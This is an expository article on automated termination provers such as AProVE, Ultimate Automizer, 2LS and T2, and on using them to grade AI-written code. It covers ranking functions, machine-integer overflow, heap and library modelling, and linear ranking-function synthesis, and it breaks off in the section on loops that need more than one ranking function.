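# Automated termination provers as graders for AI-written code

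## What a termination prover is asked and what it can answer

A termination prover is a tool that reads a program's source code and tries to prove that the program finishes on every input. Researchers have built such tools mainly for C and Java. The tools need only the code from the programmer, which makes them candidates for grading code written by a language model.

Here is a loop that a model might write as part of a larger function, to visit every second element of an array of length n:

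```c
int i = 0;
while (n > i) {
    /* use element i */
    i = i + 2;
}
```

The usual way to check that the program stops is to run it on a few values of n under a time limit, say ten seconds. A run that finishes shows that the program stops for that one value of n. A run that hits the limit is inconclusive, because the program may never stop or may only need eleven seconds. The tests can also miss a small mistake. Suppose the model writes `n != i` in place of `n > i`. Tests with n = 0, 10 and 100 all finish, but with n = 7 the counter goes 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and never equals 7, so the loop never ends.

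Infinite loops are listed as CWE-835 in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), a study of whether warnings help language models write safer code, links this weakness even to a simple request to compute the n-th Fibonacci number with a loop. The loop may never end if its body does not properly update the exit condition or a counter.

The other way is to prove that the loop stops for every n at once. A proof has to rule out all infinite paths, which observing finite runs cannot do (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026, *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*). A tester could in principle try all 4.3 billion values of a single 32-bit input, but two such inputs have about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations, and a loop that reads a new value on every pass has no finite list of cases to try.

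A termination proof doesn't show how long a program will take to finish. A loop that counts to 2^60 terminates, but at a billion iterations per second it takes about 36 years. A termination prover would correctly pass this program, even though the program would fail a test with a ten-second limit.

### States, runs and verdicts

Proving anything about a program requires a mathematical model of it. A state consists of the current point in the code and the value of every variable. At the top of the loop above, ignoring the array, the state is the pair (i, n), and if n > i, one pass changes it to (i + 2, n). *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (Ben-Amram, Genaim and Ouaknine, 2025), a survey of the mathematics, defines the transition relation T as the set of all pairs (s, s′) where the program can go from s to s′ in one step. An execution is a sequence of states in which each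 consecutive pair belongs to T.

A program terminates from a given starting state if no infinite execution begins there. It terminates on all inputs if this holds for every possible starting state. If the program reads a number from a user while it runs, one state has many possible successors, and every path through them has to end. The halting problem concerns one program and one starting state. No algorithm can decide either halting or termination on all inputs for every program, so a prover needs to be able to return "unknown".

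SV-COMP, the yearly Competition on Software Verification, runs provers on public programs with known answers. Its *Call for Participation* defines termination for the competition with the formula `LTL(F end)`, which means that every path eventually reaches the end of the program. Returning from `main` counts as reaching the end, and so does calling `exit` or `abort`, so a program that aborts on its first line satisfies the property. This property might be useful for grading because it doesn't depend on the task. The same check applies to a sorting routine and a date parser, and nobody has to write expected outputs, a reference solution or a specification first.

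A prover can return three verdicts. "Terminates" means that no allowed input leads to an infinite execution. "Runs forever on some input" means that at least one input does, so the faulty `n != i` loop gets this verdict even though it works for every non-negative even n. Sultan and colleagues show a C program in which i starts somewhere between −5 and 5, eventually reaches 0 and then never leaves the loop. "Unknown" means that the prover established neither. SV-COMP also counts crashes, timeouts and exhausted memory as "unknown". Each run in the 2026 edition had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*).

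A prover is sound if its definite verdicts are never wrong under its stated model of the program. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2011) observe in *Proving Program Termination* that a tool could meet this requirement by always returning "unknown". The hard part is to stay sound while rarely giving that answer. The competition's scoring encourages tool builders to do both. A correct "terminates" earns 2 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong "terminates" loses 32.

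The words "under its stated model" matter more than they may seem to. Ben-Amram and colleagues give this loop:

```
while (x >= 0)  x = -2*x + 1;
```

The loop `while x ≥ 0: x = −2x + 1` always terminates if x is an integer. Starting from 0, x becomes 1 and then −1, and any x of 1 or more becomes negative in a single pass. If x can be a fraction, the loop can run forever, because x = 1/3 becomes −2/3 + 1, which is 1/3 again. Two sound provers could therefore return opposite verdicts on this loop, one modelling x as an integer and the other as a fraction, and each would be correct for its own model. Which verdict is useful depends on what x is in the real program.

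### A quantity that cannot fall forever

The standard way to prove termination is to find a ranking function, a quantity computed from the program's variables that has a lower bound and gets strictly smaller on every pass through the loop. Lecture slides from the Paris laboratory LIP6 trace this method to works by Alan Turing in 1949 and Robert Floyd in 1967.

For the loop that adds 2 to i while n > i, the quantity n − i will do. With n = 7 and i starting at 0, its values at the top of the loop are

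7, 5, 3, 1, −1,

and at −1 the condition n > i fails and the loop stops, after four passes. With n = 1000 the quantity starts at 1000 and the loop makes 500 passes.

The proof that the loop stops for every n uses two facts. First, a pass begins only when n > i, so for whole numbers n − i is at least 1 at the start of every pass. Second, each pass adds 2 to i, which lowers n − i by 2. If n − i started at v and the loop ran forever, n − i would be v − 2k after k passes. That value is negative once k is larger than v/2, but n − i must be at least 1 for another pass to begin. The loop therefore stops for every n.

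Ben-Amram and colleagues state the general conditions for a ranking function ρ. For every step from a state s to a state s′ that the loop can take,

ρ(s) ≥ 0  and  ρ(s) − ρ(s′) ≥ 1.

If ρ starts at v, the loop makes at most v + 1 passes. The conditions apply only to states from which the loop makes another pass, so the final −1 above does not violate them.

In the faulty version, n − i also falls by 2 on every pass, but the condition `n != i` lets the loop continue at −1, −3, −5 and so on. The quantity therefore has no lower bound, and the proof fails. This failure does not prove that the loop runs forever, because some other quantity might have worked. Before reporting nontermination, a prover must show that an infinite run exists.

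Checking a proposed ranking function is mechanical, and provers hand the job to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers, bits or arrays can be satisfied, or gives up. The trick is to ask for a counterexample. For n − i the prover sends two formulas:

- n > i and n − i < 0
- n > i and i′ = i + 2 and (n − i) − (n − i′) < 1

The first formula describes a pass that begins with the quantity below its bound, and the second describes a pass on which the quantity falls by less than 1. The solver finds that no values of the variables satisfy either formula, so the check covers every n and i without running the loop. Solvers can also help show that a program runs forever. In experiments by Sultan and colleagues, a language model that claimed this had to describe the infinite path, and the prover Ultimate Automizer used an SMT solver to check that the program could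 follow it.

Neither formula mentions where i started. Many loops are less forgiving, and this one, adapted from Ben-Amram and colleagues, is an example:

```
y = 1;
while (x >= 0) { x = x - y;  y = y + 1; }
```

From x = 10 the values of x are 10, 9, 7, 4, 0, −5. The obvious ranking function is x itself, but to show that it works, the prover needs to know that y ≥ 1. Given only the loop, the solver will find the counterexample x = 10, y = −3, where one pass raises x to 13. The program never reaches that state, because y starts at 1 and only grows. The condition y ≥ 1 is an invariant, meaning a fact about the variables that holds every time the program reaches a given point. To establish it, the prover checks that y ≥ 1 when the loop begins and that any pass starting with y ≥ 1 also ends with y ≥ 1. With y ≥ 1 added to the formula, the solver no longer finds a counterexample, because x falls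 by at least 1 on every pass.

(The loop would in fact stop from y = −3 too, but x first climbs to 16. That proof needs several quantities that take turns in falling, a multiphase ranking function. Other loops need a lexicographic one, a list of quantities compared like words in a dictionary.)

So far the variables have been whole numbers, and a whole number that gets smaller drops by at least 1. Real numbers give no such guarantee. Take the loop

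```
while (x > 0)  x = x / 2;
```

with exact arithmetic and x = 1 at the start. The values are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They get strictly smaller on every pass and never go below 0, and the loop never ends. A strict fall and a lower bound are therefore not enough over the reals. The quantity has to fall by at least some fixed δ > 0 each time, the same δ for the whole run. Then a start at v leaves room for at most v/δ + 1 passes. The halving loop has no such δ, since its steps shrink towards zero.

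*Eventual Linear Ranking Functions* (2013) points out that the size of δ doesn't affect which loops qualify, because multiplying the function by 1/δ turns a fall of δ into a fall of 1. *Ranking Templates for Linear Loops* (2014) converts the function's values to whole numbers by dividing by δ and rounding up. With δ = 1/2, a fall from 1.9 to 1.3 becomes a fall from 4 to 3, so the argument for whole numbers applies again.

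The halving loop does stop on an actual computer, because a double-precision x that starts at 1 rounds to zero after 1,075 halvings. A prover that models x as a real number will correctly find that the loop runs forever in its model, even though the program itself finishes in microseconds.

### Who has to find the measure

In some languages, the code's author can supply a measure such as n − i. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, by default accepts a loop only with a proof that it ends. The author can write the measure next to the loop as `decreases n - i`, but often doesn't need to. According to Dafny's tutorial page *Termination*, the verifier tries B − A as the measure whenever the loop condition has the form A < B. In the tutorial's example, a loop counts up to 11 in steps of 5, and the measure goes 11, 6, 1, −4. If the verifier cannot show that the measure falls,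 it reports a failure, and the author has to supply a better measure or change the code. Loops that should run forever, such as one that processes a stream, can be marked `decreases *` to opt out of the check.

Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs, works similarly for recursive functions, which call themselves instead of looping. According to Lean's *Well Founded Recursion*, Lean first tries measures based on the sizes of the function's parameters, differences such as e₂ − e₁ where the code has already checked that e₁ < e₂, and combinations of these. If they all fail, Lean prints a table of what it could prove about each one, and the programmer has to supply a measure in a `termination_by` clause.

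Ordinary C, Java and Python code has no line that states a ranking function. Diffblue documents an optional clause for this in its C checker CBMC, `__CPROVER_decreases(e)`, but a C compiler does not require it. A termination prover therefore has to find the ranking function, and any invariants it depends on, from the code alone.

If Dafny is the grader and rejects a loop, the author knows what must be proved and where in the file to do it. An "unknown" from an automated prover on a C program doesn't give the author a line to fix. The loop may be wrong, or it may be correct with a measure that the prover did not try.

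## From real source code to a question the prover can answer

A termination proof applies to a model of the program, and C source code does not fully specify that model. Before the prover can search for a ranking function, its developers or users must make several decisions that can each change the verdict: how integers behave at their limits, what memory a pointer can reach, what library calls return, and which inputs to consider.

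### When an integer runs out of bits

In this loop, i is an unsigned 8-bit integer:

```c
for (uint8_t i = 0; i != 256; i++) { }
```

If i is a mathematical integer, it counts up from 0 to 256 and the loop stops. Here 256 − i is a ranking function, with i ≤ 256 as the invariant. But eight bits can only hold 0 to 255. After 255, i wraps around to 0, so it never equals 256 and the loop never stops.

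The next loop does the reverse:

```c
while (x > 0) x = x + 1;
```

Over the mathematical integers, a positive x stays positive and the loop runs forever. If x is a 32-bit signed integer that wraps around, it increases to 2,147,483,647 and then becomes −2,147,483,648, so the condition x > 0 fails and the loop stops.

David, Kroening and Lewis (2014) point out in *Unrestricted Termination and Non-Termination Arguments for Bit-Vector Programs* that the C standard requires unsigned integers to wrap around but leaves signed overflow undefined, although signed integers usually wrap in practice too. Because signed overflow is undefined, a compiler may assume that x never overflows, drop the repeated test and produce an endless loop. The same source code can then stop or run forever depending on the compiler's settings.

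| Loop | Mathematical integers | Wrapping integers | C standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit i, `i != 256` | terminates | runs forever | runs forever |
| signed x, starting positive | runs forever | terminates | undefined |

Less artificial code has the same problem. In *Synthesising Interprocedural Bit-Precise Termination Proofs (extended version)*, Chen, David and colleagues (2015) give the loop `for (unsigned x = 0; x <= n; x++)`, which stops for every `n` except the largest unsigned integer. A test suite could easily miss that one value.

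Another example comes from a collection of real bugs. Fathi, Purandare and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Based Slicing and Input-Driven Concretization*, ran six provers on a program containing the loop `for (div1 = 1; div1 >= 0; div1--)`, with div1 unsigned. An unsigned integer is never negative, so the condition always holds. Athena and 2LS proved that the program runs forever, while Ultimate Automizer, AProVE and CPAchecker returned "unknown". Proton wrongly returned "terminates", which would be correct if div1 were a mathematical integer.

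Language models can also get wrap-around wrong. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) gives an example in which Mistral Large 3 analyzed a loop that subtracts 2 from an unsigned x until x equals 0. The model correctly predicted that an odd x would wrap around, but it also predicted that x would eventually reach 0. An odd x stays odd after wrapping, so it never reaches 0.

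### Which arithmetic the provers use

In 2012, nearly all methods for imperative programs treated machine integers as unbounded, according to Falke, Kapur and Sinz (2012), in *Termination Analysis of Imperative Programs Using Bitvector Arithmetic*. The main tools have since taken different routes:

- T2 works with mathematical integers. Its C front end can insert a correction wherever an overflow is possible, as Brockschmidt, Cook and colleagues (2015), in *T2*, explain. After `x = x + 1`, for example, such a correction would subtract 2^32 if x had passed the largest 32-bit signed value.
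- AProVE supports both kinds of arithmetic, and the AProVE project page gives `-b` as the option for machine integers. The tool describes their behaviour with formulas over mathematical integers, so the usual methods for finding ranking functions still apply (*Proving Termination of Programs with Bitvector*).
- Ultimate Automizer first tries mathematical integers, with remainder operations to model wrap-around. It approximates bitwise operations such as `&`, and if that approximation gets in the way, it can switch to an exact model of the bits.
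- 2LS models every bit from the start.

A prover that models the program's bits exactly can still make a mistake when it checks the ranking function. *2LS for Program Analysis* (2023) illustrates this with a loop that keeps adding 1 to a signed 8-bit x. Suppose the candidate ranking function is −x. When x wraps from 127 to −128, −x goes from −127 to 128, so it rises by 255. The check computes this as a fall of −255, which wraps around to 1 in 8-bit arithmetic. So −x appears to fall by 1 and passes the check, even though the loop never stops. 2LS avoids this by doing the check with more bits. Nine are enough to reject −x here.

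Bitwise operations cause a different difficulty. Take this loop, with a positive at the start:

```c
while (x > 0) { a = a - 1;  x = x & a; }
```

`x & a` keeps only the bits set in both x and a, so for non-negative numbers the result is at most a. The loop therefore stops by the time a reaches 0. A prover that treats `x & a` as an arbitrary number can't use this bound, so it can't complete the proof. *Proving LTL Properties of Bitvector Programs and Decompiled Binaries (Extended)* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2021) reports that AProVE, CPAchecker and Ultimate returned "unknown" on this loop, while 2LS and another tool timed out after 15 minutes.

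They solve this by rewriting the program before the proof. If x and a are both non-negative, the rewritten program gives x an arbitrary value no larger than a. Otherwise it keeps the original operation. Ordinary integer reasoning then shows that a is a ranking function. Schüssele, Bentele and colleagues later gave Ultimate Automizer its own, more precise approximation in *Ultimate Automizer and the Abstraction of Bitwise Operations*.

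Machine arithmetic makes it possible in principle to decide whether any program with a fixed amount of storage terminates, because such a program has finitely many states. David and colleagues built a method for doing this that searches for a ranking function and a proof of nontermination at the same time. It does not cover recursion, the heap (memory that a program requests while it runs) or arrays of unlimited size.

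Their method also handles floating-point numbers, where rounding can change whether a loop stops. The loop `while (x > 0) x = x - 1` always stops if x is a real number, but it never stops if x is a 32-bit floating-point number that starts at one billion. Representable numbers near one billion are 64 apart, so subtracting 1 and rounding gives one billion again.

### Pointers and lists

Many loops have no integer that counts down. The second loop below, simplified from an example by Hensel and Giesl (2023), in *Proving Termination of C Programs with Lists*, follows pointers through a linked list:

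```c
struct list *tail = NULL;
for (unsigned k = 0; k < n; k++) {
    struct list *curr = malloc(sizeof(struct list));
    curr->next = tail;
    tail = curr;
}
struct list *p = tail;
while (p != NULL) p = p->next;
```

The first loop builds a list of n elements, and the second walks along it until it reaches the null pointer at the end. The second loop stops because the list is finite and has no cycle. No variable in the program holds the list's length, so AProVE has to introduce one.

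AProVE starts by compiling the C code into the intermediate language of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. This language has simple instructions for loading a value from memory, storing one and branching. AProVE compiles without optimisation, because an optimising compiler may delete an infinite loop if nothing else depends on it.

AProVE then executes the program with symbols in place of concrete values. Each symbolic state records the current instruction, the variables, the allocated memory and its contents, and formulas relating the symbols. When the program reaches a test such as k < n and either outcome is possible, AProVE follows both.

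Following every pass separately might never end, so AProVE merges states. After one pass of the first loop, k is 1 and the list has one element. After two passes, k is 2 and the list has two elements. AProVE replaces both states with a more general one in which the list has length ℓ and ends in the null pointer, with ℓ ≥ 1 and ℓ = k. Another pass from there leads to a state of the same form, so the graph of symbolic states can loop back instead of growing. The resulting graph is finite and covers every run of the program.

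Finally, AProVE translates the cycles in the graph into a transition system over integers. Leaving out details, the two loops become

- k < n and k′ = k + 1
- ℓ ≥ 1 and ℓ′ = ℓ − 1

The system no longer contains pointers, and n − k and ℓ are ranking functions. AProVE can analyze such a system with the same proof methods it uses for ordinary counting loops.

The translation loses information. For a list of unknown length, AProVE keeps the values in the first and last elements but discards those in between. It may therefore return "unknown" for a loop that depends on a value in the middle. The method also requires lists that do not share elements. Even so, AProVE proved termination for 17 of 18 terminating list programs that Hensel and Giesl submitted to a competition, while Ultimate Automizer did so for one.

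AProVE must also prove that the program never accesses invalid memory. Such an access is undefined behaviour in C, which can include running forever. AProVE may therefore return "unknown" because it could not prove a pointer valid, even if every loop has an obvious ranking function.

T2 takes a much cruder approach to the heap. According to Brockschmidt and colleagues, its C front end replaces every read from the heap with an arbitrary value and drops every write. Consider a countdown stored behind a pointer:

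```c
while (p->n > 0) p->n = p->n - 1;
```

After the translation, the loop only tests a new arbitrary value on every pass, so it can run forever even though the original cannot. T2 has an option to switch off nontermination proofs when the translation makes them unreliable.

### Recursion and threads

A recursive function adds a frame to the call stack with each call, and the number of frames may have no fixed limit. In *AProVE*, Emrich, Hensel and Giesl (2023) handle this by analysing a function without the exact stack below it and reusing the result wherever the program calls the function. In their example, a recursive function f lowers a number until it is negative, then returns it. The main program runs `i += f(op)` while i is positive. AProVE first shows that f always stops and returns a negative number. Each pass therefore lowers i, so the main loop stops too.

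Other tools are more restrictive. T2's front end copies the bodies of called functions into their callers, and in 2015 its developers listed recursion as future work. The version of 2LS that Chen and colleagues described handles only programs without recursion. *KoAT* (2026) describes a tool that accepts integer programs with function calls, including recursive ones. That tool needs another one to translate C into that form.

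Threads are harder still, because a loop such as `while (!done) { }` stops only if another thread sets `done`, so the verdict depends on whether the scheduler ever runs that thread. SV-COMP 2026 tested concurrent programs for data races, overflows, memory safety and reachable errors, but had no category for their termination, according to Beyer and Strejček's report.

### Library calls and arbitrary inputs

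Real programs call functions whose source code the prover does not have. The usual remedy is a stub, a short stand-in for the missing function. Take a loop that reads a file in blocks:

```c
while (read(fd, buf, 512) > 0) { /* process buf */ }
```

On an ordinary file of fixed size, `read` eventually returns 0 and the loop stops. A stub that can return any integer could return 512 every time, so a prover would conclude that the program runs forever. That verdict is wrong for an ordinary file, but it would be right if `fd` were a network connection on which the other side never stops sending. The loop doesn't show which of these `fd` is.

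If a stub can return everything that the real function can, the model includes every real run, so a proof that all runs in the model end also holds for the real program. But the model may also include infinite runs that the real program can't have, so a "runs forever" verdict needs a further check. AProVE handles this problem in its own approximations by reporting nontermination only if its graph describes the program exactly.

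False "runs forever" verdicts can also come from a model that allows fewer behaviors than the real program. ESBMC, a verifier with a termination mode for C, assigns arbitrary values to the variables that a loop changes and checks whether the loop can still exit. If the exit depends on the contents of a heap buffer but the tool varies only the pointer to it, the contents never seem to change and the loop appears unable to exit. ESBMC's *Termination and Non-termination* says that the tool detects such loops and treats this part of the analysis as inconclusive.

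Arbitrary inputs are still useful for finding bugs. One program in the collection that Fathi and colleagues used loops through an array of ten slots. If a slot holds a 2, a `continue` statement skips the line that moves to the next slot, so the loop examines the same slot forever. Tests that never put a 2 in the array would miss this bug. Proton and Ultimate Automizer both proved that the program can run forever.

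The researchers also replaced arbitrary inputs with fixed values, using ten sets for each program. 2LS then found an infinite run in 25 of the 56 nonterminating programs, up from 1. If a program runs forever on one of these sets, the original program can too, provided those values can occur in practice. But a proof that a program stops on all ten sets doesn't cover any other input.

### Missing preconditions

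Sometimes the fault lies in what the code's author left unsaid. Chen and colleagues give two functions, where the first calls the second:

```c
unsigned f(unsigned z) {
    unsigned w = 0;
    if (z > 0) w = h(z);
    return w;
}
unsigned h(unsigned y) {
    unsigned x;
    for (x = 0; x < 10; x += y);
    return x;
}
```

The function h runs forever if y is 0 and stops for every other y. A prover that analyzes h alone, with arbitrary arguments, will correctly report that it can run forever. But f calls h only with a positive argument, so a program that starts from f always stops. A grader that tests functions one at a time could fail h for an input that the rest of the program never passes to it.

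In conditional termination, the prover looks for a sufficient precondition, a condition on the inputs that guarantees termination. This is more useful than a single verdict. For h, 2LS finds the precondition 1 ≤ y ≤ 2^32 − 1. It then checks the call to h inside f, where z > 0 guarantees this condition, and concludes that f terminates on all inputs.

To find the precondition, 2LS starts with a single input, say y = 1, and looks for a ranking function. For that input, 10 − x works because it falls by 1 on each pass. The same ranking function works for many other values of y, and 2LS then searches for a condition that describes them. A sufficient precondition may leave out some inputs on which the code stops. In the worst case it allows no inputs, which is still sufficient but as uninformative as "unknown".

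*Program Verification via Predicate Constraint Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2020) describes a related approach that searches in parallel for a condition under which the program terminates and one under which it doesn't.

A grader can compare the precondition with the task. If the task specifies that the step size y is positive, h is correct. If it allows 0, the condition y ≥ 1 identifies the input that breaks h.

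### Programs that should keep running

A web server, an event loop or an operating system's scheduler should not stop on its own, so a proof that such a program terminates would usually reveal a bug. ESBMC has a quick first step aimed at controller loops of the form `while (1)`, which read an input, check it and update some state. If this step finds an input on which the loop can continue forever, ESBMC reports a failed verification, even when the controller is meant to run indefinitely.

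The useful requirement for these programs is that they eventually handle each request. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a program behaves over time, can express this as

G(request → F response)

where G means "at every point in the run" and F means "at some later point, or now". A server may satisfy this formula and run forever.

Liu and colleagues give a small example, in which `*` stands for an arbitrary input:

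```
while (1) {
    y = 1;  x = *;
    while (x > 0) { x = x - 1;  if (x <= 1) y = 0; }
}
```

The requirement is that whenever x is positive, y eventually becomes 0. A positive x acts as a request, and y = 0 as the response. The outer loop never ends, which the requirement allows. A run could violate the requirement only by staying in the inner loop forever without setting y to 0, which is impossible because x falls by 1 on each pass of that loop. The proof still needs a ranking function, but only for the steps between a request and its response.

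T2 can check requirements of this kind by breaking them down into questions about termination, nontermination and reachable states. Brockschmidt and colleagues describe how T2 proved that a Windows device driver eventually releases a lock after requesting it. The proof needed a fairness assumption, a condition that excludes unrealistic infinite runs. It assumed that if the driver keeps calling a certain Windows function, the function will eventually return the desired value. Without this assumption, a stub for the function could return the wrong value forever.

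T2 also verified all 56 programs in a set of temporal-logic benchmarks drawn from the Windows kernel, the PostgreSQL database and a file-system patch, taking 2.7 seconds on average.

These checks take more work to set up, because someone must define what counts as a request and a response for each server. With T2, the formula must also use the variable names that remain after compilation, which may differ from those in the source. A simpler option is to extract the body of the outer loop and prove that a single pass always finishes. That would catch a request handler that hangs, but not one that finishes without answering.

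### Which languages have a prover

C has by far the best support. AProVE, Ultimate Automizer, 2LS, T2 and several other provers accept it. The 2026 edition of SV-COMP had separate termination categories for programs with bit operations, programs that use the heap and Linux device drivers. Beyer and Strejček report that it also added one for programs that use uthash, a hash-table library.

For Java, provers analyse the compiled bytecode. *Non-Termination Analysis of Java Bytecode* (2014) compared two such tools, AProVE and Julia, and only Julia detected programs that never stop because of infinite recursion. AProVE can also translate Java into T2's input format. Brockschmidt and colleagues show a program that AProVE could not prove on its own, because it missed the invariant n < m, but that T2 proved after the translation. SV-COMP doesn't test termination for Java, so its yearly results don't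 measure how well these tools currently work.

No established prover finds termination arguments for ordinary Python, JavaScript, Go or Rust code without help. The verifiers Nagini (for Python), Gobra (for Go) and Verus (for Rust) can, like Dafny, check a measure that the author supplies. A model would have to write these measures along with its code.

Another possibility is to translate the program first. Rust compiles to LLVM's intermediate language, which T2 and AProVE can read in principle, but compiled code often uses features that the provers don't support. Emrich and colleagues list floating-point numbers and vectors among those missing from AProVE. Liu and colleagues started from compiled x86 programs and turned them back into analysable code. Their tool DarkSea proved or disproved temporal properties of eight such programs. This approach doesn't depend on the source language, but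 the programs were small and the translation took considerable engineering.

Any translation has to preserve the source language's arithmetic. The loop `while (x > 0) x = x + 1`, starting from a positive integer, behaves differently across the languages that a model might use:

| Language | What happens to x | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C (`int`) | overflow is undefined | depends on the compiler |
| Java, Go (`int`) | wraps to a negative number | stops |
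| Rust (`i32`) | wraps, or the program aborts with an error | stops |
| Python | grows without a fixed limit | does not stop by itself |
| JavaScript (`Number`) | reaches a value where adding 1 has no effect | runs forever |

If a grader translated a Python program into C with wrapping integers, a sound prover could return "terminates" for a loop that never ends in Python.

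## Finding a ranking function by solving constraints

After translating a loop into a transition system, a prover has to find a ranking function. This is easiest when the loop is linear, meaning that its condition and updates only add variables, subtract them and multiply them by constants. The prover can then choose the form of the ranking function first and solve for its coefficients.

Bagnara, Mesnard and colleagues (2010) point out in *The Automatic Synthesis of Linear Ranking Functions* that every deterministic loop that stops has a ranking function, namely the number of passes remaining. Searching for a ranking function without restricting its form is therefore as hard as deciding termination, but searching for a linear one is much easier.

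### Solving for one linear function

Ben-Amram and colleagues work through a small loop that runs while x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1. Each pass lowers x by at least y, and y stays the same or grows. If x′ and y′ are the values after the pass, four inequalities describe the loop:

1. −x ≤ 0
2. −y ≤ −1
3. x′ − x + y ≤ 0
4. y − y′ ≤ 0

The prover starts from a template, a formula with unknown coefficients. Here it is f = a·x + b·y + c, and the prover needs values of a, b and c for which f meets the two conditions for a ranking function on every pass:

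- f is bounded below: a·x + b·y + c ≥ 0
- f falls by at least 1: (a·x + b·y + c) − (a·x′ + b·y′ + c) ≥ 1

The difficulty is that the conditions must hold on every pass, which means for all of the infinitely many values of x, y, x′ and y′ that satisfy the four inequalities.

Farkas' lemma removes this difficulty. If a list of linear inequalities has a solution, the list implies another linear inequality exactly when you can derive it by multiplying the listed ones by non-negative numbers, adding them and, if necessary, loosening the constant. For example, adding inequalities 2 and 3 gives x′ − x ≤ −1, so x falls by at least 1 on every pass. Inequality 1 provides the lower bound x ≥ 0, so f = x is a ranking function.

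A prover can't rely on spotting the right sum, so it treats the multipliers as unknowns too. Let m₁ to m₄ be the multipliers that derive the lower bound, and n₁ to n₄ those that derive the fall. In each derivation, the coefficients of x, y, x′ and y′ have to match those in the condition:

| Matching | Bounded below | Falls by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | m₁ + m₃ = a | n₁ + n₃ = a |
| y | m₂ − m₃ − m₄ = b | n₂ − n₃ − n₄ = b |
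| x′ | m₃ = 0 | n₃ = a |
| y′ | m₄ = 0 | −n₄ = b |
| constant | −m₂ ≤ c | n₂ ≥ 1 |

The program's variables no longer appear, which leaves a finite list of linear constraints on eleven unknown numbers. A linear-programming solver can find values that satisfy such a list.

This system is small enough to solve by hand. In the middle column, m₃ and m₄ are 0, so b = m₂, which can't be negative. In the right column, b = −n₄, which can't be positive. So b = 0, which makes n₂ = a. Since n₂ is at least 1, so is a. The constant c must be at least 0. The linear ranking functions for this loop are therefore exactly a·x + c with a ≥ 1 and c ≥ 0, and f = x is the simplest.

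Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko published the best-known version of this method in 2004. Their version eliminates a, b and c, so the solver only has to find the eight multipliers, and then computes the coefficients from those. If the variables are rational numbers, the method is complete, meaning it finds a linear ranking function whenever one exists. Kirack Sohn and Allen Van Gelder had used similar ideas in a 1991 method for logic programs, and Bagnara and colleagues proved that the two methods succeed on exactly the same loops.

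The method also handles a loop whose body contains an `if` statement. The prover writes one list of inequalities for each branch, with separate multipliers, but uses the same a, b and c throughout. Suppose a loop runs while x and y are both non-negative, and each pass lowers either x or y by 1. Then x + y falls on every pass, although neither variable does so on its own.

### Whole numbers and starting values

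Most program variables are integers, which makes the problem harder. Take another example from Ben-Amram and colleagues:

```
while (y <= x && x + y >= 1)  y = y - 2*x + 1;
```

If x and y both start at 1/2, each pass sets y to 1/2 − 1 + 1 = 1/2, so the loop never ends, and no method that allows fractions can prove termination. But over the integers, x + y is a ranking function. The loop condition implies that 2x ≥ 1, so an integer x must be at least 1, and each pass lowers x + y by 2x − 1, which is at least 1.

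To find this function, the prover first has to add x ≥ 1 to the loop's inequalities. In general, it needs the integer hull, the tightest set of linear inequalities that all the whole-number transitions satisfy. The method for fractions will then find a linear ranking function if there is one. But computing the hull can take exponential time.

For rational variables, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a linear ranking function exists. Ben-Amram and Genaim proved that the problem is coNP-complete for integers, so a polynomial-time algorithm for that case would imply P = NP. If no linear ranking function exists in that case, there is a short proof of this that a computer can check quickly.

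A prover can avoid this extra computation by letting integer variables take fractional values. Any ranking function it finds is still valid, because the transitions it considers include all the integer ones, but it may miss ranking functions that work only for integers. *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops* (2012) notes that the original completeness statement for Podelski and Rybalchenko's method did not make this limitation clear.

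So far, the variables could start with any values that satisfy the loop condition. Real programs usually set some of them first, and using that information exactly is much harder. *The Hardness of Finding Linear Ranking Functions for Lasso Programs* (Ben-Amram, 2014) shows that with restricted starting values the question becomes PSPACE-hard for rationals, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For integers, the known lower bound is now far higher. According to Ben-Amram and colleagues, the problem is Ackermann-hard, which rules out any algorithm whose running time is bounded by a fixed tower of exponentials.

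Provers therefore use invariants to approximate the states that a program can reach. A separate tool can supply the invariants beforehand, or the prover can search for an invariant and a ranking function together. In the earlier loop, y starts at 1, and while x ≥ 0, each pass subtracts y from x and adds 1 to y. The prover can give the invariant a template, p·x + q·y ≤ r, and require the invariant to hold at the start and after every pass. One solution is p = 0, q = −1 and r = −1, which gives the invariant y ≥ 1, together with the ranking function f = x.

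The joint search takes more computation because the prover must include the invariant among the inequalities it multiplies and adds up. The invariant's multiplier is unknown, and it multiplies p, q and r, which are also unknown. The constraints therefore contain products of unknowns and are no longer linear, so a linear-programming solver can't handle them directly.

### When one function is not enough

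If y can start at any value, the loop needs a different proof:

```c
while (x > 0) { x = x - y;  y = y + 1; }
```

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, use this loop to show the limits of a single linear function. They treat the variables as mathematical integers, so overflow plays no part. One pass changes f = a·x + b·y + c to a·(x − y) + b·(y + 1) + c, so f falls by

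a·y − b.

This amount has to be at least 1 for every y. If a is positive, a sufficiently negative y makes it negative, and if a is negative, a sufficiently large y does. So a must be 0, and b must be −1 or less. But then f = b·y + c, which drops below zero once y is large enough, while x may still be positive and the loop still running. So no choice of a, b and c satisfies both conditions.

The loop does stop, though. Here is the run from x = 3 and y = −2:

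| At the loop test | x | y | −y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| After pass 1 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| After pass 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 3 | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| After pass 4 | 5 | 2 | −2 |
| After pass 5 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| After pass 6 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

While y is negative, subtracting it makes x larger. Once y is positive, x falls by at least 1 on every pass.

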